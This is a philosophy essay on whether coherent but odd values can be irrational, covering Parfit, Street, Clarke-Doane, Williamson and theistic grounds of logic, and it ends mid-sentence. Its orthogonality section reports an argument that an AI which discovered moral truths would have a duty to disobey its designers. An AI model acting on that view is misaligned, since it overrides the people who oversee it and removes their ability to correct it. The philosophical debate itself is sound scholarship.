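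This last reply seems right, but it helps most when the supposed aim of agency is minimal. Ferrero says that all sides share a basic concept of an agent as someone who acts intentionally, chooses and responds to reasons. Korsgaard and Velleman offer rival accounts of what this involves. If a "shmagent" chooses and responds to reasons but doesn't care about becoming a unified person, he may be an agent after all, in which case Korsgaard's account is wrong. Agency in the basic sense is very hard to avoid, but it is compatible with counting grass. If constitutivists add a further aim to agency, they can derive more norms from it, but they then have to show that the grass-counter has that aim. Ferrero defends only the general strategy and doesn't try to derive any particular norms from it, so he could be right about Enoch's objection without giving the grass-counter any reason to change his life.

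### Future Tuesdays

Realists can argue that some values are irrational even though those values fit together perfectly and conflict with nothing the agent has accepted, so realists don't have to look for hidden commitments.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* contains the best-known example. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those that will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the operation will happen to him and how much it will hurt, and he has no strange theories about Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes, he will mind the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thinks this preference is plainly irrational, because the day of the week makes no difference to how much a pain matters.

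If Parfit is right, a person can be coherent, know all the relevant facts, and still be irrational in what he wants. That contradicts Hume and economists who think that preferences need only satisfy the axioms to be rational.

A constitutivist might try to reach the same verdict without realism. Smith says that desires are open to criticism when they aren't suitably general, and one that makes an exception for Tuesdays looks like a good example. His newer argument also applies, since the man is interfering with his later self. But it is hard to say how general a desire should be. Parents who care more about their own children than about other people's also make an exception, and few people think they are irrational. If we allow the parents' exception because it is reasonable and reject the Tuesday exception because it is arbitrary, we are relying on a judgement about what is worth caring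 about, as Broome did when he decided which outcomes Maurice could distinguish.

### Street's eccentrics

Sharon Street replies to Parfit in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She calls Parfit's man, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, an ideally coherent eccentric, along with the grass-counter, Hume's man with the scratched finger, and a Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer. Each has very odd values but makes no mistakes about the facts or about what follows from his values. Realists use these characters to argue that coherence isn't enough.

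Street's own view is a kind of constructivism, on which truths about reasons depend on what follows from the standpoint of someone who already values things. Some of this is constitutive of valuing, such as giving some weight to the means to an end one values. If the grass-counter said that he had decisive reason to get to the park, that the bus was the only way there, and that he had no reason whatever to take it, we would doubt that he meant the first claim. But Street thinks that these constitutive requirements have no particular content, and that everything else about someone's reasons depends on the values they happen to have. Her method is much like Korsgaard's, but she denies that it leads every agent to morality.

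Street claims that once we fill in the psychology of any of the eccentrics, as with the grass-counter, either they no longer seem irrational or we can't really imagine them. The Tuesday man is a good test of this claim because Parfit tells us so little about what his week is like.

Suppose first that the man doesn't mind pain while it is Tuesday. Some patients who take morphine report that they still feel their pain but that it no longer bothers them. If something similar happened to him every Tuesday, it would be sensible for him to book his operations for that day.

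Parfit said, however, that the man minds pain on Tuesdays as much as anybody. In that case, he willingly books the operation on Monday and begs the surgeon to cancel it on Tuesday morning. If he knows himself at all, he expects this, and he may have to hide his telephone on Monday night so that he can't call the hospital in the morning. With this conflict every week, he no longer looks like a calm person with one unusual taste, and his other values may give him plenty of reasons to want a more settled life.

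Realists have a good answer to the first version. It changes the example, because Parfit's claim was about suffering, and a sensation that doesn't bother the man isn't suffering. They can agree that he has no particular reason to avoid it. The second version keeps the suffering, but it isn't clear that the man's conflict makes him incoherent. On Monday all his preferences fit together. He knows they will change overnight, but people often expect their preferences to change without thinking that their present ones are mistaken. Realists say we can explain what is wrong with booking the operation only if we add that tomorrow's agony already matters today.

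Street can reply that this addition is what is in dispute. Nearly all people care about their whole future, so we feel that the man has overlooked something, but we may be applying our own values to someone who doesn't share them. Realists can in turn explain that a fuller story makes eccentrics seem less irrational because it helps us understand why they want what they want. It is easy to mistake such an explanation for a justification. A detailed biography of Caligula might make his cruelty intelligible without giving him any reason to be cruel.

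In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argues more directly for realism, claiming that everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, whatever else they want. If reasons depended on our desires, someone who still didn't care about future agony after careful, informed thought would have no such reason, and Parfit finds this impossible to believe. Street accepts that this follows from her view, and thinks such a being is possible in principle but extremely unlike us.

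### What the imagined cases can settle

Imagined people are most useful against claims about *every* possible agent, since one coherent counterexample refutes such a claim. But a writer can easily call an imagined person perfectly coherent while imagining someone who is confused.

Intuitions about whether these people are irrational are weaker evidence. We would expect to find the Tuesday man irrational whether Parfit is right, because the man ignores a reason he has, or Street is right, because he ignores something almost everyone values. If both theories predict this reaction equally well, it can't favour either one.

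The intuitions can still show that people use "irrational" in the thick sense. Someone who finds it incredible that agony might give a person no reason to avoid it also has grounds to doubt Street's view, just as an implausible conclusion in population ethics can be grounds to doubt a premise. The strength of those grounds depends on whether the intuition responds to a fact about reasons or only expresses a concern that humans share, and we can't tell which from the imagined case.

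### The man on the lawn

If Gewirth's argument succeeded, the grass-counter could go on counting but would have to respect other people's freedom and well-being. Smith's argument would also require him to help others develop and keep their abilities. Korsgaard's would require him to value humanity in himself and in others, and perhaps to develop his neglected talents. So he would not be allowed to force the whole town to count for him, even though his preferences satisfied every axiom. But none of these arguments shows that he is wrong to enjoy counting, which on Smith's view is as optional as a taste for pistachio.

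Street would want to know more about the man who counts blades of grass. If he is lonely and counts because he is afraid of people, he has values that counting doesn't satisfy, and he may have good reason by his own standards to stop. But suppose that his species survived by noticing small changes in meadows, and that grass absorbs him as faces and music absorb us. He may find it odd that we spend our evenings listening to string quartets, and if we told him that he was wasting his life, it would sound like a remark about our own tastes.

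Realists can accept this story without changing their minds, because it explains why he loves grass but doesn't show that grass is worth loving. Some will still say that he is missing friendship, knowledge or beauty. Others already think pleasure is good, and his life contains a great deal of it, so they can agree with Street that he has a reason to count but disagree about why.

A better test would be a man who gets no pleasure from counting blades of grass and isn't curious about the result. He isn't anxious when he stops, and he can't say what he sees in it, but after full reflection it is still the only thing he wants to do for its own sake. Street has to say that he has reason to count if he values it. Realists can say that he has none. But without the pleasure, curiosity and anxiety, it is hard to tell whether we are still imagining someone who values counting or only someone who keeps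 doing it.

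## Arguments that truths about value are themselves necessary

Realists can say that a man has no reason to count grass, whatever he wants, only if some truths about value don't depend on him. Many realists hold that the basic truths about value are also necessary, and that people discover them by thinking, much as mathematicians discover theorems. A critic who knew such truths could use them against the grass-counter without breaking Hume's law, because they already contain an "ought".

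### Clarke, Price and their successors

Samuel Clarke, an English clergyman, was one of the philosophers Hume attacked for basing morality on eternal relations. In lectures he gave in 1705, Clarke argued that some actions fit their circumstances and others don't, and that we can see this by reason as plainly as we see relations between numbers. He compared someone who denies an obvious duty to someone who denies that twice two is four. But he also noted that people who understand a simple sum can't help believing it, while people who see what is right can still refuse to do it, even though they are required to.

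Richard Price, a Welsh minister, defended a similar view in *A Review of the Principal Questions in Morals* (1758). He thought that nobody, including God, could make ingratitude right by deciding that it was, any more than they could decide how many angles a triangle has. In his view, circumstances can change what we ought to do, as when a promise turns an optional errand into a duty, but the principle that promises bind us stays the same. Price went further than Clarke about motivation. He found it inconceivable that someone could see that he ought to do something and have no motive to do it.

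Parfit and Scanlon are the best-known recent defenders of necessary truths about reasons. In *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014), Scanlon gives the example that if a piece of metal is sharp, that is a reason not to press your hand against it. Whether the metal is sharp is contingent, but Scanlon thinks the conditional truth doesn't depend on how the world happens to be. Parfit compares our knowledge of such truths to our knowledge of logic and mathematics. Neither thinks that people who deny a truth about reasons must be contradicting themselves, so they can't prove it by logic alone.

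### From one case to a principle

The usual argument that some moral truths are necessary starts from supervenience, the principle that two cases can't differ morally without differing in some non-moral way. It would be odd to say that one man's life is a waste and another's isn't if the two men, their histories and their surroundings are alike in every other respect. Nearly all moral philosophers accept the principle.

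Suppose the grass-counter's life is a waste.

1. Let N be a complete non-moral description of his life and everything around it.
2. By supervenience, any possible life that fits N is morally just like his.
3. So, necessarily, any life that fits N is a waste.

In symbols, the conclusion is □∀x(Nx → Wx), where W stands for "is a waste" and □ now means "necessarily".

The argument is valid, but it doesn't help the critic much. N includes every blade the man has counted and the weather each day, so the conclusion applies only to him and his exact duplicates. To get a principle about wasted talent, the critic has to decide which details matter, and supervenience doesn't help with that. The argument also works from the opposite premise: if the man's life isn't a waste, then, necessarily, no life that fits N is a waste. Both sides can therefore claim that their verdict is necessary, so its necessity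 can't be used to show which verdict is right.

N also includes what the man wants, so Street can accept the argument too. Any exact duplicate of him values the same things, so if reasons depend on what a person values, the duplicate has the same reasons. "Anyone who fits N has reason to count grass" would then be a necessary truth, but one that depends on desires.

### A separate kind of necessity

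Supervenience is about which differences are possible, and Kit Fine thinks philosophers have used the wrong kind of possibility. In "The Varieties of Necessity" (2002), he traces metaphysical necessity to the natures of things. Gold must have atomic number 79 because of what gold is. But if wrongness is a further property that we can't define in non-moral terms, nothing in the nature of pain or of wrongness seems to guarantee that causing pain for fun is wrong. Fine concludes that such principles have their own kind of necessity, which he calls normative. He compares it to the necessity of the laws of physics, which rule out things that are still metaphysically possible.

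Gideon Rosen developed the idea of normative necessity in "Normative Necessity" (2020). Roughly, he counts a principle as normatively necessary if it would still have been true whatever the non-normative facts had been. For example, cruelty would still have been wrong however many people had enjoyed it.

If wrongness is a further property, it seems that it could be missing from a possible world otherwise exactly like ours, and realists have struggled to explain why it can't be. Fine and Rosen can avoid this problem by saying that it can be missing, though only in worlds that are normatively impossible. But this commits them to a world where people torment each other for fun and do nothing wrong, which many philosophers find absurd. If Fine and Rosen are right, moral principles aren't necessary truths in the way theorems are, because in the broadest sense they could have been false.

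### Torture and the number seven

Williamson (2021), in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, argues instead that moral truths need no special treatment. The sentence "Four good nurses helped" combines a mathematical word, a word of praise and a job title, so a single theory of meaning has to cover all three. He favours a theory that identifies a state of affairs by the possible worlds in which it obtains, so two sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds express the same state of affairs.

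If torturing people for fun is necessarily wrong, then it is wrong in every possible world, just as 7 is prime in every possible world. On Williamson's theory, torture for fun being wrong and 7 being prime are therefore the same state of affairs. He agrees that this sounds strange, but he thinks the difference between moral and non-moral truths lies in how we represent the world. Similarly, "furze" and "gorse" name the same plant, but someone can learn both words without realising that they do. Philosophers who want finer distinctions can object that only the truth about torture involves wrongness.

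The grass-counter has known since childhood that 7 is prime. If Williamson is right, the grass-counter therefore knows of a state of affairs that other people can describe in moral words, but this has taught him nothing about torture. Even if a theorem and a moral truth describe the same state of affairs, someone who knows the theorem still has to discover the moral truth in moral terms.

### Proof and agreement

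The philosopher James Rachels thought that people couldn't know moral truths the way they know mathematical ones, because mathematics has proofs. Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology*, answers that a proof shows only that a theorem follows from some axioms. A utilitarian could choose moral axioms and derive theorems from them in the same way.

Not all mathematical axioms are self-evident, though Rachels might reply that they are. The axiom of replacement in standard set theory is roughly that if we apply a definable rule to every member of a set, the results also form a set. It implies that there are some extremely large infinite sets, and few people would find it obvious on first hearing. According to Clarke-Doane, it is plausible because it lets us prove other things that we already find plausible. Moral philosophers often work similarly, using a method that Rawls called reflective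 equilibrium. They start with judgements about cases, look for principles that fit, and revise whichever seems less secure.

People also disagree about mathematics more than its reputation suggests. Hermann Weyl rejected a principle on which calculus depends, that any non-empty set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound. Edward Nelson doubted that every whole number has a successor. Very few people take sides in these disputes, but Clarke-Doane argues that we should measure disagreement only among people with an opinion, since most have no view about the axioms at all. Everyone except philosophers who reject mathematics altogether accepts that 1 + 1 = 2, but people agree just as widely that it is wrong to burn babies for fun. He adds that moral disagreements often follow people's interests and religions, while mathematicians' disagreements mostly don't and so are harder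 to explain away.

However, mathematicians agree very well about what follows from what. In 2011 Nelson announced a proof that the standard axioms of arithmetic are inconsistent, but he withdrew it within days, after Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk pointed out a mistake. Moral philosophers can agree about derivations too, as they do about Arrhenius's theorems. But mathematicians can do most of their work without deciding which axioms are true, whereas the grass-counter can't decide how to live just by learning what follows from various moral axioms.

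Harman suggested another difference between mathematics and ethics, that physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe, whereas nobody needs moral principles for that. Clarke-Doane accepts that this may favour some mathematics over ethics. But physicists probably don't need the axiom of replacement, so the argument supports only part of what mathematicians believe. Paul Horwich has since defended a version of Harman's point, arguing that science justifies mathematical beliefs when we read them as being about physical things such as spacetime. In *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath* (2024), Clarke-Doane objects that modern physics doesn't usefully distinguish physical things from mathematical ones.

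### Why our beliefs would be reliable

In 1973 Paul Benacerraf asked how people could know anything about numbers, which have no effects on anyone. Hartry Field sharpened the question. He argued that even if we assume our mathematical beliefs are true and we have some reason to hold them, we should begin to doubt them if it seems impossible in principle to explain why they match the facts. We can explain why our beliefs about trees are mostly right, since trees reflect light into our eyes and our ancestors fared worse when they failed to notice them. We can't explain our beliefs about numbers in the same way.

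Street raises a similar problem for moral realists. We can conceive of endless moral systems, and natural selection favoured beliefs that helped our ancestors have children. She argues that it would be an astonishing coincidence if these beliefs were also true.

Clarke-Doane doubts that the two problems are equally serious. The sentence "2 is prime" is about a number, but "Osama bin Laden was wicked" is about a man, who certainly had effects. Wickedness itself may have no effects, but perhaps being a restaurant has none either, since the effects all come from the cooking, serving and paying. Yet nobody finds it mysterious that we can recognise restaurants. If the local diner weren't a restaurant, people wouldn't pay to eat there, and we wouldn't believe it was one.

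One might answer that anyone who understands "restaurant" and knows about the cooking and paying in the diner can tell that it is a restaurant, whereas the meaning of "wrong" doesn't settle which acts are wrong. Clarke-Doane replies that even restaurants leave room for doubt, because some metaphysicians believe that only particles exist. This reply is rather weak, because the dispute about particles doesn't affect where we eat, whereas we may be living in the wrong way if Street's worry is justified.

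### Many geometries

Field grants that one kind of realist can meet his challenge in mathematics. Euclid's parallel postulate implies that two lines crossing a third eventually meet if the angles between them on one side add up to less than 180 degrees. This is true in Euclidean geometry and false in hyperbolic geometry. Physicists can investigate which geometry best describes space, but mathematicians no longer ask which is correct as pure mathematics, because each is true of the lines it describes.

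Clarke-Doane's *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation* describes pluralists who extend this to other parts of mathematics. The axiom of choice says that, given any collection of non-empty sets, some function picks one member from each. Pluralists think the axiom is true of some set-like things and false of others, which we might call "shmets". On their view, if mathematicians had rejected the axiom, they would have had true beliefs about shmets. Pluralists therefore needn't explain how mathematicians managed to get the axiom right, because their beliefs would have been true whether they accepted or rejected it.

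Clarke-Doane makes an exception for at least part of arithmetic. Pluralists need definite facts about which theories are consistent, that is, whether any possible proof in a theory ends in "0 = 1". If questions about consistency also had many equally good answers, it would be unclear what pluralists were claiming.

Berry, in *(Probably) Not Companions in Guilt*, defends a less radical version. She thinks that questions about the ordinary whole numbers have right answers, even if nobody can prove them, but that mathematicians may also study any other structure they can coherently describe. For example, they could study a structure that leaves out 17, where sums that would have come to 17 come to 13 and products that would have come to 17 come to 22. Hardly anyone would find this interesting, but it would be just as legitimate. On this view, explaining why mathematicians are reliable mainly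 requires explaining how they avoid incoherent descriptions.

Moral realists can't easily borrow this explanation. Beings with different stomachs might use "edible" for different foods, and neither they nor we would be mistaken. Berry argues that realists want "permissible" to work differently. If another community permits torture and guides its conduct accordingly, realists say it is wrong about what is permissible, not right about something else of equal standing. So coherence is not enough to make moral beliefs true, and realists need another account of how we find the true ones.

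### Many oughts

Realists could try accepting pluralism about ethics as well. Clarke-Doane argues that this would leave out what we wanted moral truths for, which is to settle questions such as whether to kill one person to save five.

1. If each geometry is true of its own lines, there is nothing left to ask about whether the parallel postulate is really true.
2. Suppose there are likewise many properties that resemble being what we ought to do. We ought₁ to kill the one, and we ought₂ not to. Both are facts, whatever anyone thinks.
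3. Someone who knows both facts still has to decide whether to kill the one. She can accept as many theories as she likes, but she can do only one thing.
4. A linguist might tell her that the English word "ought" refers to ought₁. That is a fact about English, and she can still wonder what to do.
5. So knowledge of normative truths doesn't settle what to do.

Clarke-Doane argues that even someone who knows that an act is good can still ask whether to do it. He calls this the new open question argument because it extends Moore's question about "good".

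The conclusion is meant to hold even if pluralism about ethics is false. In logic, a valid argument stays valid when we add premises. Clarke-Doane argues that, similarly, if knowing that she ought to kill the one settled what to do, it would still settle it after she learned that she ought₂ not to. It doesn't, so Clarke-Doane concludes that this knowledge never settled what to do. But deliberation may not work like a valid argument. The fact that it is raining may settle whether to take an umbrella until we notice the gale. Clarke-Doane could reply that what we ought to do, all things considered, already depends on the gale. That is true, but a realist can add that it also depends on what we ought₂ to do, to whatever extent that matters.

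He concludes from the comparison that mathematics may consist of facts that don't depend on us, even though two people who accept different axioms can both be right. He thinks practical questions are the reverse, because we have to answer them one way or the other but no fact determines the answer.

### Ought-plus and other replies

Eklund (2020), in *The Normative Pluriverse*, points out that properties resembling "ought" are very easy to find. For example, we could say that you ought+ to do something if you ought to do it and it isn't helping someone across the street on a Thursday. Even when you ought to help someone across the street on a Thursday, it is false that you ought+ to. Learning this doesn't disrupt anyone's deliberation, because we care about what we ought to do, and the existence of a slightly different property doesn't threaten that.

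Eklund still thinks the challenge is serious, but it depends on rivals that are more like "ought" than ought+ is. They might have to be normative themselves, with as good a claim to guide us. It is then much less obvious that such rivals exist, and step 2 of the argument becomes a substantial assumption.

Berry, in *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, denies that the question stays open. Perhaps nobody who understands "ought" can sincerely accept that she ought to do something without intending to do it, except through weakness of will. Meeting people who live by ought₂ might still make someone reconsider, but she would then be asking the ordinary moral question of whether she really ought to kill the one.

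Sarah McGrath objects that some facts plainly do settle what to think. If we know that it will rain tomorrow, that settles whether to expect rain. Clarke-Doane denies even this. He replies that someone may doubt *modus ponens*, as some logicians who accept contradictions do, and can then ask whether to reason by our logic or by another. His answer makes the argument more general and less damaging to ethics. The Tortoise also granted every fact about what followed from what, and still had to decide whether to accept the conclusion, Z. If the conclusion about killing the one is open only in the sense in which Z was open, moral truths may require as much of us as logical ones, though neither kind compels anyone.

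### Williamson's realism and the 2026 response

Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025) argues that we often state moral truths that don't depend on our minds, and that we know many of them. Street describes a case in which two communities use "good" for different properties, and she takes this to be a difficulty for realists. Williamson replies that both communities may be stating mind-independent truths, and that one of the properties may still be more natural, meaning roughly that it marks a deeper division in the world.

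Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, accepts nearly all of this and says that realism of this kind is easy to establish. But he argues that if one community kills one person to save five and another lets the five die, they still disagree about what to do, even if each knows every fact about both properties. He considers four replies that Williamson might give.

- People can know what they ought to do without wanting to do it. He answers that his argument is about deciding, not wanting.
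- The real "ought" is the more natural property. He borrows an example from Eklund about two communities that call different foods tasty. If one community's favourite foods all contain the same chemical element, its word may mark a deeper division, but that doesn't give it better taste. If "natural" is itself a term of praise, the other community can have its own version of that too.
- There are no rivals to "ought". He answers that we could still ask whether to consult it. To decide to rescue a drowning child, we need to know that the child is drowning and that we can help, but perhaps not that helping would be good.
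- Knowing what we ought to do just is settling what to do. He asks what "settling" means. If it is a relation between facts, it has rivals like everything else. If it is a commitment, then something other than a fact ends our deliberation.

The last answer also applies to Berry's suggestion, since on her account a competent speaker who accepts that she ought to do something already has an intention. Whether to build the intention into accepting the truth seems to be the most important choice for a realist. A realist who does so leaves no gap between accepting the truth and deciding, but then has to explain how reasoning could give a new intention to someone like the grass-counter.

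Clarke-Doane stipulates throughout his example that we really ought to kill the one, and really ought to be guided by "ought". He therefore allows that moral truths place requirements on people, but denies that knowing about a requirement settles what to do.

### What convergence would take

Suppose someone claims that every able reasoner would end up with the same values because of truths like these. The claim needs at least three premises:

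- *Truth*: there are truths about value, and they are the same for everyone.
- *Discovery*: enough reasoning leads to them from any starting point.
- *Motivation*: anyone who accepts them is moved to act on them.

J. L. Mackie rejected *Truth* in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), arguing that moral claims are meant to describe objective values but that no such values exist. Street accepts that there are truths about reasons but denies that they are the same for everyone. Pluralists accept so many truths about value that these truths would not lead everyone to the same conclusions.

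A realist can accept *Truth* and deny *Discovery*. Parfit's man who ignores future Tuesdays knows all the ordinary facts and makes no mistakes of logic, so on Parfit's own view, knowing the facts and reasoning logically needn't reveal what matters. Reflective equilibrium makes a person's beliefs fit together, but people who start from different judgements may reach different conclusions, as Smith's Shinger and Shcanlon did. Defenders of *Discovery* can say that able reasoners also grasp truths about value directly. But if reasoners must grasp these truths to count as able, then able reasoners will agree by definition.

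Internalists think that sincere moral judgements bring some motivation with them, and externalists deny this. If the grass-counter says, "Yes, my life is a waste", and cheerfully goes back to counting, internalists conclude that he must be repeating what others call a waste. Externalists think he may mean it. On their view, moral beliefs usually motivate people because most people also want to do what is right, and he doesn't. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith supported internalism by observing that when good people change their minds about what is right, their motives reliably change too. If this happened only because they wanted to do whatever was right, he argued, they would care about rightness itself and not directly about their children or friends. Externalists answer that people can care about both, and that a wish to do right is useful when they no longer feel affection.

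Smith defended only a qualified internalism, on which people who judge that they ought to do something are either motivated to do it or practically irrational. This makes *Motivation* a requirement of rationality. The grass-counter would be irrational to ignore his own judgement that he ought to stop, but we couldn't predict that he would stop.

Hume thought that beliefs alone never motivate anyone. If he was right and moral judgements do motivate, they can't be mere beliefs, which is why some internalists say that these judgements express attitudes. For them *Motivation* is easy to defend, but *Discovery* becomes doubtful, since learning facts wouldn't be enough to change the man's attitudes. Externalists can easily say that he could learn the truth about his life, but find it harder to say that it would move him.

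Even if all three premises are true, people could still have different final values. The truths about value might allow many kinds of life, including one that involves some time counting grass. Someone slightly motivated by such a truth may also have other, stronger desires.

### The orthogonality debate

This disagreement takes a practical form in the debate over Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Some moral realists reject the thesis because they think a superintelligent AI would master calculus and the logic of necessity, and would use the same general ability to discover that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't. Their argument requires all three premises and an AI that is rational in the thick sense. Bostrom anticipated this objection, and in a passage that *The domain of orthogonality* examines, he allows that there may be moral facts that move anyone who fully understands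 them. The thesis could still be true, because an agent might be excellent at finding means to its ends but lack whatever faculty it needs to understand those facts.

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, tries to defend the thesis without settling whether there are moral truths. Suppose we could build an oracle, a machine that accurately predicts the results of any given action, and connect it to a less intelligent agent with almost any goal. The agent would ask the oracle about each option and choose the one that best served its goal. The combined system would be superintelligent and keep that goal. This is a strong argument because the part that predicts doesn't need to share the goal of the part that chooses. Realists can call the system irrational in the thick sense, but the thesis concerns only how well it achieves its ends. Armstrong accepts some exceptions. An agent can't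 stay highly intelligent for long if it succeeds in its aim of becoming less so, and it can't function if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down. Some goals are also mathematically incompatible with a change in intelligence. For example, an agent might aim to become a more intelligent being and then prove that being's Gödel sentence, which says in effect that the being can't prove it. These exceptions exclude only a few unusual goals, and they don't favour kind goals over trivial ones such as counting grass.

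Three papers from 2026 show that the question is still disputed. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, and so have never been separate from values. That may be true of animals, but the argument links intelligence to survival, not to moral truth, and engineers may build minds in other ways. *Architectural Wisdom* accepts orthogonality and concludes that designers must supply wisdom separately, as a means of judging whether a goal is worth pursuing at all. Sekatskaya, in *Against Coercion*, returns to the comparison with mathematics. A human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who prove a theorem correctly will all reach the same result, and if moral truths are real in the same sense, she thinks there is a decent chance that humans and AIs will agree about them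 too. But like Samuel Clarke, she holds that people can recognise an obligation and still break it. She adds that an AI that discovered such truths, and was a genuine moral agent, would have a duty to disobey designers whose instructions conflicted with them.

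## Arguments from what makes necessary truths necessary

People who compare moral truths to theorems usually take it for granted that theorems are necessary. Philosophers have also asked what makes them necessary, and some of the answers might bear on value even if the theorems don't. For example, if the laws of logic were a god's thoughts, a man who cares only about counting blades of grass might want to find out what that god thinks of him. If they were only rules for using words, he could perhaps keep counting without reconsidering his values.

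### Numbers and formal laws

Platonists think that mathematical truths describe abstract objects, such as numbers and sets, which exist outside space and time. On this view, the grass-counter's clients pay him to find out about such objects, but the existence of these objects doesn't imply anything about what he should care about. Plato himself believed that goodness was one of these objects, and that people who really knew it would live by it. But many modern platonists about mathematics believe in numbers without believing in Plato's Form of the Good.

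Gila Sher thinks logic rests on formal laws, which are even less likely to favour one way of life over another. Roughly, a feature is formal in her sense if it survives when we replace things one for one with other things. Being three in number is formal because we can swap three blades of grass for three friends and still have three. "Everything is either grass or not grass" is true because any collection, together with whatever lies outside it, includes everything, and that holds for collections of friends too. A law that favoured friends over grass would fail once we swapped them, so it wouldn't be formal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that for Sher the formal laws also ground the norms of logic, but these norms apply to reasoning about any subject, and the grass-counter can follow them too.

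Ash and Clarke-Doane, in *Intuition and Observation*, extend pluralism from mathematics to logic and possibility. Kripke thought that a carpenter who had used a different block of wood would have made a different table. Ash and Clarke-Doane think that the same table could have come from another block in one sense of "could" but not in another, and that the only question left is which sense to use for a given purpose. If they are right, our purposes help settle which necessities we reason with, so we can hardly learn from those necessities what our purposes should be. They think the rival "oughts" can't help us either, since we ought to use the utilitarian's "ought" by its own standard, and the same is true of Kant's.

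### God's understanding and God's will

René Descartes and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz both thought that necessary truths depend on God, but disagreed about how. In 1630 Descartes told Marin Mersenne that God had been as free to make the radii of a circle unequal as he had been not to create the world. He later wrote that every reason why anything is true or good depends on God in this way. Leibniz objected in the *Monadology* (1714) that necessary truths depend only on God's understanding. God sees that they are true and can't change them. Leibniz had already argued in his *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686) that goodness doesn't depend on God's will either, because if anything God did would have been good just because he did it, he would deserve no praise for what he actually did.

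On Leibniz's view, God values what is best because it is best. The grass-counter would be wise to ask for God's opinion, but that opinion wouldn't make friendship better than counting grass. On Descartes's view, God's will makes things good. But God could then have made counting grass the best of lives, and the grass-counter still needs a reason to care about what God happened to will.

Descartes's view also threatens the idea of necessity, because if God could have made a contradiction true, it is hard to see why the laws of logic couldn't have been different. Descartes answered that God made them necessary but didn't have to. Anderson and Welty (2011), in *The Lord of Noncontradiction*, reject the extreme position that nothing is necessary, partly because it would mean God could know that he doesn't exist. They leave open whether Descartes held that position.

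### From the laws of logic to God

Anderson and Welty's own view is closer to Leibniz's. They argue that the laws of logic are God's thoughts, and that we can prove God's existence from them.

1. The laws of logic are necessary truths. One of them is that no statement is both true and false.
2. Only something that exists can have a property, and being true is a property. The laws are true in every possible world, so they exist in every possible world.
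3. Any physical thing might not have existed, so the laws aren't physical.
4. The laws are about something, namely truths and falsehoods. Rocks and clouds aren't about anything, and ink on a page is about something only because somebody means something by it. Only thoughts are about things in their own right, so the laws are thoughts.
5. They can't be our thoughts, since we might not have existed. They must belong to a mind that exists in every possible world, and a mind like that belongs to a person, whom we call God.

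If this is right, atheists who use logic to argue against God are relying on him. Anderson and Welty don't claim that their argument is beyond dispute, and they expect critics to deny that the laws of logic are real things or that they are thoughts.

Step 4 is the easiest to doubt. When the grass-counter and his client both believe a theorem, each has his own thought, but what they believe is the same. A law of logic might be something that many people can think without being anyone's thought. Anderson and Welty reply that it is simpler to count such things as mental than to add a new category for them. Bozzo, in *Are Propositions Divine Thoughts?*, objects that their view has the odd consequence that our thoughts either are the same things as God's or contain parts of God's mind.

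### From God's thoughts to God's values

Suppose that the argument succeeds. Someone might then continue it:

1. A necessary mind grounds the laws of logic.
2. That mind values friendship more than counting grass.
3. So the grass-counter should value friendship more than counting grass.

Anderson and Welty's argument doesn't support the second claim, because none of their premises is about value. By their reasoning, every necessary truth is one of God's thoughts. If it is necessarily true that friendship is better than grass, God thinks so. But if it is necessarily true, as Street believes, that a person's reasons depend on what they already value, then God thinks that instead. Anderson and Welty also acknowledge that their argument doesn't show that there is only one necessary mind, and two such minds might want different things.

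Even if the second claim is true, the conclusion follows only if people should value whatever this mind values, and logic's dependence on the mind doesn't establish that. The grass-counter depends on his parents for his existence and on farmers for his food, but he needn't share their tastes. He would be wrong to disagree with God about logic, but only because God's thoughts about logic are true. To show that he would also be wrong to disagree about grass, his critic needs a truth about value.

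God could give the man a reason to stop counting by threatening to punish people who waste their talents. The man might then do more mathematics as a precaution, but he would go back to counting as soon as God withdrew the threat, because the threat would change only what he values as a means. *Ethics and Theism* (2025) adds that it can be rational to ignore such a reason if you don't believe that God exists. Similarly, if it is going to rain, you have most reason to take an umbrella, but it can be rational to leave it at home if you don't believe it will rain.

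### Goodness as God's nature

Some theists fill the gap by identifying goodness with God. In *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), Robert Adams argues that God is the standard of goodness and that other things are good by resembling him. William Alston compared God to the metal bar in Paris that once defined the metre. A table was a metre long if it matched the bar, and nobody had to check the bar against a further standard. If Adams and Alston are right, God can't value the wrong things. And if God's nature couldn't have been different, basic truths about goodness are necessary. Anderson and Welty hint at something similar when they write in their last sentence that God can't be illogical for much the same reason that he can't be immoral.

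The classic difficulty comes from Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. We can ask the same about goodness. If God loves kindness because it is good, then its goodness doesn't come from his loving it. If kindness is good only because God loves it, then cruelty would have been good if he had loved it.

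Adams and Alston answer that God is loving by nature, so he could never have loved cruelty. But we can then ask whether being loving is good because God is loving or would be good anyway. Alston replies that every account of goodness has to stop somewhere, and that stopping at God is no more arbitrary than stopping at a principle such as "love is good". This is a fair reply, but it doesn't help someone whose argument for God starts from the laws of logic. That argument concludes only that there is a necessary mind, which might be cruel or indifferent. Before we treat that mind as the standard of goodness, we have to find out whether it is loving, and we would be relying on our existing belief that love is better than cruelty. The grass-counter could consult that belief without the argument from logic.

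Adams also compares his identification with the discovery that water is H₂O, which nobody could have made just by thinking about the word "water". *Ethics and Theism* denies that moral words work like this. We test claims about right and wrong against imagined cases, such as a surgeon who cuts up one healthy person to save five patients, but nobody could have discovered what water is made of by imagining cases.

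### If there were no God

*Ethics and Theism* also argues that neither arithmetic nor morality depends on God at all. To find out whether a building depends on a particular block in its foundations, we ask whether the building would stand without it. The article applies the same test to arithmetic:

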